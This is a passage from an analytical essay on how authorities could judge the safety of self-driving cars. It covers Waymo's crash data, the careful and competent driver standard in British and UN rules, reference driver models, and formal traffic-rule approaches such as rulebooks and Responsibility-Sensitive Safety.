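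By this benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes involving an injury over the same distance. Waymo had about 180, or 82% fewer. It had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The injury crashes break down by type as follows:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
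| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Rear-end crashes improved least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the Waymo is probably the car in front. An independent study described below found that in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

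The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking is probably not the main explanation. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

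Other limits are harder to dismiss. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and its cities have little snow. It pools data from all its software versions, arguing that this is normal in safety research and that recent versions account for most of the miles. The serious-injury figure leaves out crashes for which Waymo could not get a police report in time. Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a separate result on deaths. The formula for a record with no deaths does not apply here, since Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

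The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has checked the overall result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this test, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury figures somewhat because there were fewer people to injure, but it cannot explain the lower crash rate.

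The two studies also show how much the measured reduction depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute puts it at 1.27. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counted only crashes that police had recorded. Waymo concentrated on the busier streets where its cars drive, and added its allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there is 90% by its own figures and about 76% by the institute's. The studies cover different periods, but an authority that demanded an 80% reduction could pass or fail the same cars depending on whose benchmark it chose.

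In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Harkey, the institute's president, described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems fair. The results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have greatly reduced injuries on the streets where they have driven, but an authority can learn little from them about other companies, most of which publish few or no mileage figures.

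Waymo could gather this evidence only after deployment. Before that, an authority would have had to rely on substitutes such as simulated crash rates. Waymo presents the comparison as a later check. It uses its own release criteria to support its claim that a version is safe enough.

### What a good average can hide

A simple argument for approving a system with a record like Waymo's is that allowing it on the road prevents injuries, which is the main purpose of road safety law. The system injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and its miles replace theirs.

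Waymo's miles may not all replace human driving, however. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis could draw passengers from public transport, which is much safer than any car. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but the right test is how many of its miles replace human-driven ones. Its injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so it reduces total injury crashes if more than about 18% of its miles do so, which is very likely. A system only 10% better than human drivers would need about 90% of its miles to replace human driving, which is much less certain.

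Koopman and Widen's main objections would apply even if every automated mile replaced one driven by a human. One is that the system may shift risk from one group to another. A town might have ten road deaths a year, two of them pedestrians. Automated cars might cut the total to five, but four of those would be pedestrians. People in cars would be much safer and pedestrians twice as likely to die, although the pedestrians may never have chosen to use the technology. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total risk falls.

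Waymo's record shows no such shift onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, which is a strong point in its favour, but this took a long time to establish. In the institute's smaller sample, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate. That estimate was based on only three crashes, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher. Getting results for smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or firefighters at the scene of a crash, would take even longer.

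A company's cars can also crash less than average even if the computer drives worse than a person would. Suppose they crash 10% less than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, and they would crash even less with a person at the wheel. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, since the braking system offsets the computer's mistakes. They cite an analysis of a driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, even though their cars did much better than the American fleet as a whole.

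A different objection is that a good overall record does not excuse negligence, just as a person "who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, courts ask what happened in that case. Koopman and Widen therefore want negligent driving by computers to be extremely rare, however low the overall crash rate.

Finally, breaking the law might reduce harm. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs when it detects no one. It is hit from behind less often, so it has fewer crashes overall. They would still call the risk unreasonable, and argue that if a company finds a traffic law too strict, it should lobby to change it. I find this persuasive when breaking the law would spare the car's passengers bruises but endanger a pedestrian the car may have failed to detect, and less so when everyone would be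 safer, including pedestrians, and the law is slow to change.

Much of Koopman and Widen's case is a prediction that the public will not accept such outcomes, and it could be wrong. A better reason to limit what a good average can excuse is that the company owes the woman with the pram reasonable care, and it cannot meet that duty by being careful with other people. But if an authority applies such limits and rejects cars that would halve the town's deaths, five more people die each year, and they had claims too. The case for such limits is strongest when the company could fix the problem at reasonable cost and still save the others.

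### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose redefining safety so that a system is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Constraints can include absence of unreasonable risk, positive risk balance, limits on the risk to a particular group, and rules about the car's conduct. A system that fails one constraint cannot make up for it by doing better on another. The town's cars would meet a limit on total deaths but exceed a limit on pedestrian deaths, so they would not be acceptably safe.

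They also count property damage, injured animals and harm to society as losses. This wider definition matters in cases like San Francisco's, where by August 2023 the fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, for example by stopping in the way. Officials could not definitively link any of these to an injury, and a stationary car that delays a fire engine may never appear in crash statistics. One constraint might require a car to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the software calculates no risk of a collision.

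Nolte and colleagues reply that broader definitions of risk already exist, and that adding "loss" mainly moves the complexity to another word. They prefer to extend "harm" to cover damage to things people value, such as mobility or respect for the law. ISO 26262's appeal to society's moral concepts might also seem broad enough already. Koopman and Widen answer that companies trying to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading, so a standard should be explicit. They are probably right about the companies, but their definition doesn't specify who counts as a stakeholder or what happens when stakeholders' demands conflict. Someone still has to choose the constraints, and too many could keep every system off the road.

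### The cost of waiting

People who favour early deployment argue that delay causes deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. It found that early release would prevent more harm. According to Koopman and Widen, the study popularised the idea that being 10% better than human drivers should be enough.

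The study could assume that a system is 10% better, but an authority would need about 18 billion miles of driving to confirm this for deaths. If the system is actually worse, releasing it early causes more deaths among today's road users, who are exposed to the risk for the benefit of later ones. The public may also demand more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a survey suggesting that people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

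The argument is much stronger for a system that already has a long record. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, keeping its cars off streets like those where they already drive would lead to more injuries. For a new system, the argument supports a small, closely monitored release, which limits the damage if the developer is wrong.

### Why Britain rejected a number

The British government has to set a safety standard for approving self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, considers a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performance equal to the safest drivers. It rejects this for three reasons. For some time, British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a system has met the target. A fair benchmark is hard to find, because risk varies between types of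 road, local data are thin and some police forces' records are unreliable. Most importantly, the minister must decide before the vehicles have driven at scale, so collision figures would arrive too late.

These are good reasons not to make a number the test for approval, but weaker reasons not to set one afterwards, when a large fleet could produce the data and missing a target could trigger an investigation. The government plans to assess the vehicles' performance every year. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires safety principles that aim to make British roads safer overall, but the draft principles don't specify how much safer.

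Instead, the government proposes to judge whether vehicles behave like careful and competent human drivers. It considered a higher standard, but argued that this would delay deployment and the safety benefits it expects. It also accepts part of the case against relying on totals, since the consultation rules out improving overall safety at the expense of any group of road users. The draft principle is weaker, because vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, and it does not define how much extra risk to pedestrians that would allow.

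## The careful and competent driver as a standard

British courts have long judged drivers against a hypothetical good driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, as amended, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. They drive dangerously if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the competent and careful driver as the legal benchmark for human driving.

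The test is how a person drove, whatever the outcome. Overtaking on a blind bend is dangerous driving even if the road beyond turns out to be empty, and a driver who hits a child running out between parked cars may have done nothing wrong.

Nobody has written down everything a careful driver does. Courts have not needed a full description because magistrates and jurors mostly know what decent driving looks like, and they judge one incident after it has happened. An authority approving an automated car has to judge its driving in advance, in situations that nobody has listed, so it needs a more detailed description of how a careful driver behaves.

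### From driving offences to vehicle approval

The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three possible standards for automated vehicles in their joint report of January 2022:

- **A:** as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **B:** as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.
- **C:** safer overall than the average human driver.

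The car that misses the pram by a few centimetres falls short under option A, because a careful driver would have given the woman room, but not under option B, because there was no accident. Option C is a form of positive risk balance and would not count a near miss. Only option A gives the woman grounds to complain about how the car treated her.

Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the standard. The contents list of the joint report, on the Scottish Law Commission's website, includes the objections that all three options were too low and that any standard must be measurable. The commissions left the choice to ministers.

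The government of the day chose option A. According to *Automated vehicles*, the June 2026 consultation, 56% of respondents to that proposal supported it and 39% opposed it. The same standard might also protect people who have just taken over from the car. A UK government policy paper lists a recommended defence for someone charged with an offence over their driving immediately after a handover, if they drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances.

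The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* then required ministers to frame the safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft principles published in June 2026 set the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows. One of the government's reasons was that nobody could define a higher standard. When it asked what a better-than-careful driver would do, many respondents described things that careful drivers already do.

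The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted its own regulation on automated driving systems in the same month. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as UN Regulation 185. The draft text quoted in the British consultation requires a system, "as a general concept", to be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) reported that the regulation's supporters included China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and that it would take effect in about a month, although the British government expected this to happen in early 2027.

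A phrase written for prosecuting individual motorists has therefore become the common standard for approving machines in much of the world.

### The ten draft principles

The British draft defines the standard by describing behaviour. Officials found that people who were asked about careful and competent driving kept mentioning the same five themes. They wrote principles for each theme, then added others on overall safety and on issues specific to automation. The grouping below roughly follows theirs, with the number of each principle in brackets.

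| Theme | What the vehicle should do |
|---|---|
| Traffic rules | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions (1) |
| Vehicle control | Drive smoothly and stably, even when something unexpected happens (2) |
| Hazards | Anticipate and detect hazards, and respond in good time (3) |
| Road conditions | Adapt to the road and the weather (4) |
| Other road users | Be predictable and signal clearly (5); interact safely with everyone, especially people most at risk (7); respond to emergency services (8) |
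| Overall safety | Make the roads safer for all, without a disproportionate rise in risk to any group (6) |
| Automation | Drive itself only within its design limits (9); suit the territory where it will operate (10) |

Under Principle 10, if a developer argues that its car is safe by comparing it with human drivers, or by using data from them, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This rules out seeking easy approval by outperforming a benchmark that includes many drunk drivers or was collected on wide American streets. The principle does not clearly forbid training the car on recordings of worse drivers, as long as the evidence for its safety comes from better ones.

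The principles can also conflict. At the crossing without lights, principle 7 favours slowing for the woman with the pram while she is still half turned away. Principle 5 favours doing what other people expect, and a driver close behind may not expect the slowing. A careful human resolves this by easing off early, so that nobody is surprised. The draft does not rank the principles or specify how far an authority may compromise one to satisfy another.

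Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, set out a law firm's objection to the wording of principle 7. The draft gives being "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people as an example of interacting safely, and the firm considers this weaker than the standard it is supposed to explain. That seems right, because having been considerate would not be much of a defence for a driver who knocked a cyclist off their bike.

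The technology industry likes the draft better. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports both the standard and the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets, though it wants more guidance. It also asks the government to apply the principles flexibly, judging "classes of behaviour proportionately and in context". This is a fair point, since human examiners also overlook small lapses, but such flexibility could let a developer treat one bad incident as an acceptable member of a good class. The government left explainability out of the principles, intending to deal with it elsewhere.

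The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have responded by the end of November. In mid-October, techUK still expected the department to analyse the responses. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still called the statement a draft on 27 November, two days after MPs had debated driverless vehicles. He reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that the statement contains no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the cars. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

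### Judging the car as an examiner would

The principles are too general to determine on their own whether a car passes or fails. Someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and one method is to ask people who judge drivers professionally.

Britain's driving-test agency, the DVSA, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, which are specific driving skills that an assessor can look for. They adapted these from the framework that examiners use with human candidates. The competencies will first be used to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes, and the government expects them to support full authorisation later.

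The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more demanding comparison for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the examiner training programme at the CBR, the body that runs Dutch driving tests. Because such drivers exist, an authority could in principle have several of them drive the same road as the car and compare their driving with the car's.

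The approach also suits how the public thinks. In six workshops commissioned by the British government, participants usually described careful driving by what drivers do rather than how often they crash. They found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but liked it more once they understood that it meant better than average. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

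An examiner can notice things that don't appear in crash figures, such as a car creeping towards someone on a crossing. In Britain, a human candidate fails the driving test for a single serious fault. Under the same rule, a developer could not offset a frightening manoeuvre against hours of smooth lane keeping.

The standard is difficult to apply because experts disagree about what makes a driver good. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) found that earlier work linked good driving to many qualities, including courtesy, assertiveness, empathy, comfort and fuel economy. An assertive driver and a courteous one will act differently at a narrow bridge. Two examiners can settle which response is better by discussing it, but a developer testing millions of simulated encounters needs criteria a computer can score.

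### Judging the car against a model driver

A reference driver model is a set of equations that describe how a good human driver would respond to a conflict. The developer runs the model and the automated car through the same simulated conflict. If the model driver avoids the crash, the crash was preventable and the car should avoid it too.

UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping, includes two models of a careful and competent driver. One of them, the Careful and Competent Driver Model, came from Japan's carmakers. It divides the driver's response into perceiving the risk, a delay before braking, and the braking itself, with a fixed value for each.

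Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h in a busy motorway lane. A slower car in the next lane, doing 35 km/h, starts to move across in front of it. The gap is closing at 25 km/h, or about 6.9 metres per second.

1. **Perception.** Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the model driver ignores sideways movement until the other car's centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It then needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in. The gap shrinks by 2.8 metres in that time.
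2. **Delay.** Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes begin to act, which costs 5.2 metres.
3. **Braking.** The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there until both cars are moving at the same speed. This takes 5.1 metres.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 13.1 metres, measured when the other car drifts past the 0.375-metre mark. If the gap is 13.5 metres, the model driver avoids the crash with less than 40 cm to spare, so a crash at that gap counts as preventable and an automated car that has one falls below the standard. If the gap is 12 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 15 km/h, and the crash counts as unpreventable.

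Whether a careful driver would have avoided a crash depends on the figures chosen for the model driver. A model driver who reacted 0.3 seconds sooner would need only 11 metres, so the 12-metre crash would count as avoidable. The figures therefore need to describe careful drivers accurately.

The other model in Regulation 157, the Fuzzy Safety Model, grades danger by degrees and brakes in proportion, so it can start slowing gently while the risk is still slight. This seems closer to how good drivers behave, but it requires more assumptions about what they notice and how much it worries them.

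In 2024, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested whether either model could predict how people avoid collisions. They used recordings from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors fitted to their own cars. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues report that neither model could, and that both departed significantly from human behaviour. The Careful and Competent Driver Model generally responded later than the drivers did, while the Fuzzy Safety Model generally responded earlier.

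The late response is the more serious problem. The volunteers were not selected for being especially careful, so a model that reacts after they do can hardly represent a careful driver. Using it as the standard would excuse crashes that ordinary people would have avoided. A careful driver would ideally react earlier than ordinary people, so the Fuzzy Safety Model's earlier reaction is not necessarily an error. It may still be the wrong benchmark if it brakes when even a very good driver would see no need to, because an automated car could then fail for driving sensibly.

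Waymo uses a different model, NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its researchers fitted the model to recordings of such drivers in real conflicts. The modelled driver's reaction time varies with how quickly events contradict the driver's expectations, so it is short when a car swerves across and longer when one drifts. Because NIEON is based on how attentive people reacted, it probably describes a good driver's reactions better than a sum of standard delays does. One reservation is that Waymo built the benchmark it uses to judge its own cars.

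All three models also represent only what a driver does once a conflict is developing, but much of careful driving consists of avoiding conflicts. In 1899, Henry Bliss became the first person known to have died in an American car crash, after a car hit him as he stepped off a streetcar in New York. A parked truck had forced the car to pass unusually close to the streetcar. A prosecutor charged the driver with manslaughter, but the driver was acquitted because the collision was unintentional. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest that even perfect reactions might not have saved Bliss. But the driver could perhaps have expected passengers to get off the streetcar and slowed down before entering the gap. A reference model that began when Bliss stepped into the road would not cover that earlier decision.

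Waymo's researchers have a separate measure for part of the problem, which scores how surprising each lane change or braking manoeuvre is compared with what other road users would have predicted. A car that rarely surprises people should start fewer conflicts. But it might score well and still fail to anticipate a passenger stepping off a streetcar, since driving steadily through the gap would surprise nobody.

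### What the UN guidance leaves to the maker

The guidance proposed at the UN forum to accompany Regulation 185 does not choose between examiners' competencies and the several competing models. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal of 31 May, under which the manufacturer would explain how it determined and applied the standard, whether through a reference driver, behaviours or some other way. A fuller version, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that no approach is presumed better than another and that a manufacturer may combine several. Under a further proposal in the GlobalAutoRegs database, the guidance would create no new requirements, its examples would not be compulsory, and authorities would judge each safety case on its merits.

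A model of motorway cut-ins does not help assess driving at a crossing, and an examiner's checklist is a poor way to measure reactions in tenths of a second. Making either Regulation 157 model compulsory for every system would have been a mistake, given how both performed compared with real drivers.

But the maker makes most of the decisions that determine how strict the standard is. It chooses the reference driver, the recordings behind it, the behaviours to test and how to allow for national differences. The fuller version of the guidance calls for appropriate selection, processing and interpretation of data about human drivers, which leaves the maker wide discretion. In the 12-metre cut-in, a maker whose car crashed could use the Careful and Competent Driver Model and report that the crash was unpreventable. A rival using a model that reacts faster would have to report a failure for the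 same driving, although both could truthfully say they had applied the competent and careful standard.

An authority can limit this without imposing a single method. It could require the maker to fix its benchmark before running the tests and to justify it against recordings of real drivers. It could also ask for results under at least one other benchmark. If the car passed one and failed the other, the maker would have to explain why the first better describes a careful driver.

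### Drivership: what drivers do and what they ought to do

Behind the choice of model is a disagreement about whether the benchmark should describe real drivers or better ones. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo, address this with a concept they call Drivership. It defines good driving as meeting the expectations that road users have of each other, and they take their main distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri:

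- **Empirical expectations** are beliefs about what people will do, based mostly on experience. Many drivers expect others to speed.
- **Normative expectations** are beliefs about what people ought to do. The same drivers may think that everyone should keep to a safe speed.
- **Furtherance expectations**, which the paper adds, are beliefs about what people could do to make the roads better than they are now.

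After a minor collision on a freeway, for example, experience may suggest that the other driver will drive away. Most people think both drivers ought to pull over onto the shoulder. Researchers and police may think it safer for both to take the next exit and stop there, away from fast traffic. If enough people came to agree, this would become what drivers ought to do.

Drivership is the set of normative expectations that society shares, as far as it is feasible to meet them. That makes it a reasonable account of the careful and competent driver. It explains why a benchmark drawn from all drivers is too low, since that benchmark includes drunk drivers, and people expect some drivers to be drunk but do not accept it. It also includes expectations about conduct that carries no clear risk of injury, such as cutting in at the front of a queue.

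The scheme puts safety first, so a discourteous manoeuvre can still count as good driving if it is safe, but an unsafe one never can, however courteous. The British draft may set a slightly higher standard, because principle 7 includes consideration for the people most at risk. A car that edges up to the woman with the pram is arguably safe if it can always stop, but it is inconsiderate.

An automated car also has to account for what people actually do. If most drivers on a road go through as the light turns amber, the driver behind will expect the automated car to go through too, and may hit it when it stops. A careful driver does what they should while allowing for others who don't, for instance by watching the car behind and braking early. Imitation learning mainly teaches a model to copy what people do, without distinguishing it from what they should do.

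The concept gives less guidance on how to find out what society expects. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest consulting road rules, training materials, interviews and expert judgement, and concede that some norms are unsettled. In one American survey they cite, 19% of people thought that talking on a hands-free phone while driving was dangerous, but 42% supported a law against it. Norms can also discourage safe driving. If insurers charge more to drivers who brake hard, people may come to feel that they shouldn't brake hard, although doing so is a common way of avoiding a crash.

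Letting developers assess their own cars is also risky. Under the Drivership account, a risk can be reasonable even if it ends in a severe collision, provided that the driver behaved properly. This is defensible, and criminal law treats human drivers similarly. But a company that defines proper behaviour, builds the model that represents it and then scores its own cars decides what it owes to everyone else on the road. If the company published its benchmark, other road users could at least object to it.

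### Must a car that can see more do more?

Suppose the woman with the pram crosses an unlit road at night in dark clothes. An attentive human driver would not see her until it was too late. The automated car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in darkness, could have detected her 100 metres away, but the car still hits her. Has it met the standard of a careful and competent driver?

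On a simple reading, an automated car that hits someone still meets the standard if a careful and competent human driver would have hit her too. The British draft only requires equivalence with that driver, and the proposed UN guidance describes the competent and careful driver as a technology-neutral comparator. Reference models tend to lead to the same result. In the 12-metre cut-in, the model driver takes 1.15 seconds to perceive the risk and get to the brake. If a computer needed only 0.3 seconds, a car with the same brakes could avoid a crash from about 7.2 metres. If that car crashed from 12 metres, it would still pass under the model, even though it had nearly 5 metres more than it needed to avoid the crash.

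Besides the model driver, Regulation 157 contains a formula for slower vehicles cutting in, which allows a delay of only 0.35 seconds once the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane. This formula can require the system to avoid crashes that the model driver would have had. The regulation evidently does not always set the limit at human reactions.

In British law too, when a court asks what a competent and careful driver would have done, the 1988 Act requires it to consider both what the accused could be expected to know and anything the accused is shown to have known. A driver who knows that a deaf child often plays behind a certain hedge must drive with that in mind, even though a stranger could not be blamed for passing at the usual speed. By the same reasoning, if the car's lidar detected the woman and its software identified her as a person, the car should be compared with a careful driver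 who knew she was there, and who would have stopped.

The harder case is a car that had the information to recognise a hazard but failed to, perhaps because the lidar returned a clear signal and the network misclassified the object as a bush. Nobody would blame a person for not seeing what human eyes cannot, but the developer chose to install the sensor and decided how well to train the network that interprets it. Drivership helps somewhat, because it limits expectations to what is feasible, and what is feasible changes. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues give the example of braking from 60 mph, where the average passenger car needs 132 feet to stop and the record is 86 feet. Nobody can reasonably demand 75 feet, but they treat 125 feet as a feasible expectation and 175 feet as too long to be an acceptable norm. Similarly, once most automated cars can detect pedestrians in the dark, failing to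 do so may come to be regarded as a defect, like bad brakes.

One objection is that this penalises developers with better equipment. If a car with lidar must avoid more crashes than a car with only cameras, a company could lower its obligations by leaving the lidar out. Requiring every system to at least match a careful human driver, whatever sensors it carries, removes most of that incentive. Each system would also have to act on what it actually detected, and authorities could raise the minimum for all systems as better sensors become common. A company might still leave out sensors to avoid having to act on what they detect, but its cars would crash more.

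A careful driver who is unsure of what they see slows down a little and looks again, and an automated car can do the same. It should not act on everything its sensors pick up, because a car that braked for each faint return from a hedge would be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

A car that senses better than a human should not be judged more leniently on its other skills. It may see a pedestrian at 100 metres in the dark and still be worse than a person at telling, from the angle of her shoulders, whether she is about to cross. An examiner would mark detecting her and predicting her movement as separate skills.

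A number of people who answered the government's 2025 call for evidence thought that equivalence to a careful human was unambitious for machines with such capabilities. Many respondents may have meant that a car should use the capabilities it has. The government's case against a higher standard is a fair reply to a demand for superhuman driving in general, but it does not apply to this narrower demand. An authority could ask the developer to list and explain every simulated crash in which the model driver would also have crashed but the car's own sensors and brakes were good enough to avoid it.

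## Traffic law and formal rules as tests of conduct

People disagree about what a careful and competent driver would do, so applying that standard requires judgement. Traffic law seems more definite because legislators have already written it down, it binds everyone, and a computer can check compliance with a speed limit in millions of simulated drives. If all responsible driving could be defined by rules like speed limits, an authority could assess it by counting the breaches in a developer's test results.

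### From the Highway Code to logic

In Britain's Highway Code, rules that use MUST or MUST NOT in capitals are legal requirements, and breaking them is an offence. Most of the others describe good driving, in phrases like "should" and "take extra care". In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) set out to put the Code's rules on junctions into a form a computer can reason with. They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into the programming language Prolog, so that a person and a car could work from the same text.

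One of these is Rule 171, which covers junctions with a stop sign and a solid white line. Drivers must stop behind the line and then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". A simple formal version might be:

- may_enter(v) ← stopped_behind_line(v) ∧ safe_gap(v)
- safe_gap(v) ← for every approaching vehicle w, arrival_time(w) > clearing_time(v) + m

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". Vehicle v may enter if it has stopped behind the line and there is a safe gap. The gap is safe if every approaching road user will take longer to arrive than the time v needs to clear the junction plus a margin m.

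The first line nearly copies the Code, but an engineer made up the second. If the car needs four seconds to clear the junction and the margin is two seconds, a vehicle approaching at 30 mph must be at least 80 metres away. With a margin of one second, 67 metres is enough. Developers who chose either margin could truthfully say that they had implemented Rule 171. Even for "stopped", someone has to choose how slow counts as stationary and for how long.

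Words like "reasonable" and "when safe" are harder still to turn into formal rules, because drivers and courts have to judge each case. An engineer can replace "safe" with a fixed margin that a machine can check, but the margin may be too short on ice and needlessly long on a dry, empty road.

Sartor and colleagues handle exceptions to traffic rules by separating detection from judgement. In their simulation, a monitor, like a roadside camera, records a potential violation if a vehicle does not stop at a red light. A second program, the validator, checks whether the vehicle had permission to enter the junction anyway. An ambulance has permission, so its violation is "mitigated", while an ordinary car's is "punishable".

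This is a sensible division of labour, similar to the one between police and courts, but it can easily go wrong in the details. Read literally, the monitor's rule also flags a car that is still braking towards the line, so the result depends on where the camera points. A car that a police officer waves through would be punishable until someone added that exception too. The system also assumes that the vehicle's sensors are right, so a car that mistakes a red light for a green one would pass its own legal check.

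### Ranking the rules

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can't stop in time, but could miss the child by swerving across a solid white line. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed the rulebook, a general way of handling such conflicts.

In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible drive a violation score, which is zero if the drive complies fully and rises as the breach gets worse. The rules are ranked by priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. The ranking can be partial, so the developer may leave two rules unranked against each other, and some drives then cannot be compared.

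| Rule, highest priority first | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone (impact speed) | 15 km/h | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line (distance over it) | 0 | 0.8 m |
| Keep the ride smooth (sideways jolt) | 0 | High |

Swerving scores worse on the two lower rules, but better on the one above them, so the rulebook selects it.

Strictly ranking the rules also causes trouble in ordinary traffic. Suppose a van has broken down beside a solid line, and the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against holding up traffic. The car will wait until the van moves, because no delay can outweigh crossing the line by even a centimetre. If the developer swaps the two rules, the car will cross the line to save a second. The Highway Code allows drivers to cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe, and the developer would need to add that exception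 and define "safe".

Still, a rulebook gives an inspector something specific to challenge. Britain's draft principles are unranked, so each developer will settle conflicts between them privately. If developers had to publish a ranking, an inspector could ask why one put passengers' comfort above leaving room for a cyclist.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It translates the duty of care into physics, starting from five rules that a driving instructor might give:

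- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way when you should, and do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder. The hardest the front car might brake is b_max. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

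It describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes as gently as the rules allow. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
2. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
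3. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

That is 2.8 seconds of driving, longer than the two-second gap (40 metres) that the Highway Code recommends. But if the developer commits its car to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum falls to about 36 metres, so, as with reference driver models, the result depends heavily on who chooses the numbers.

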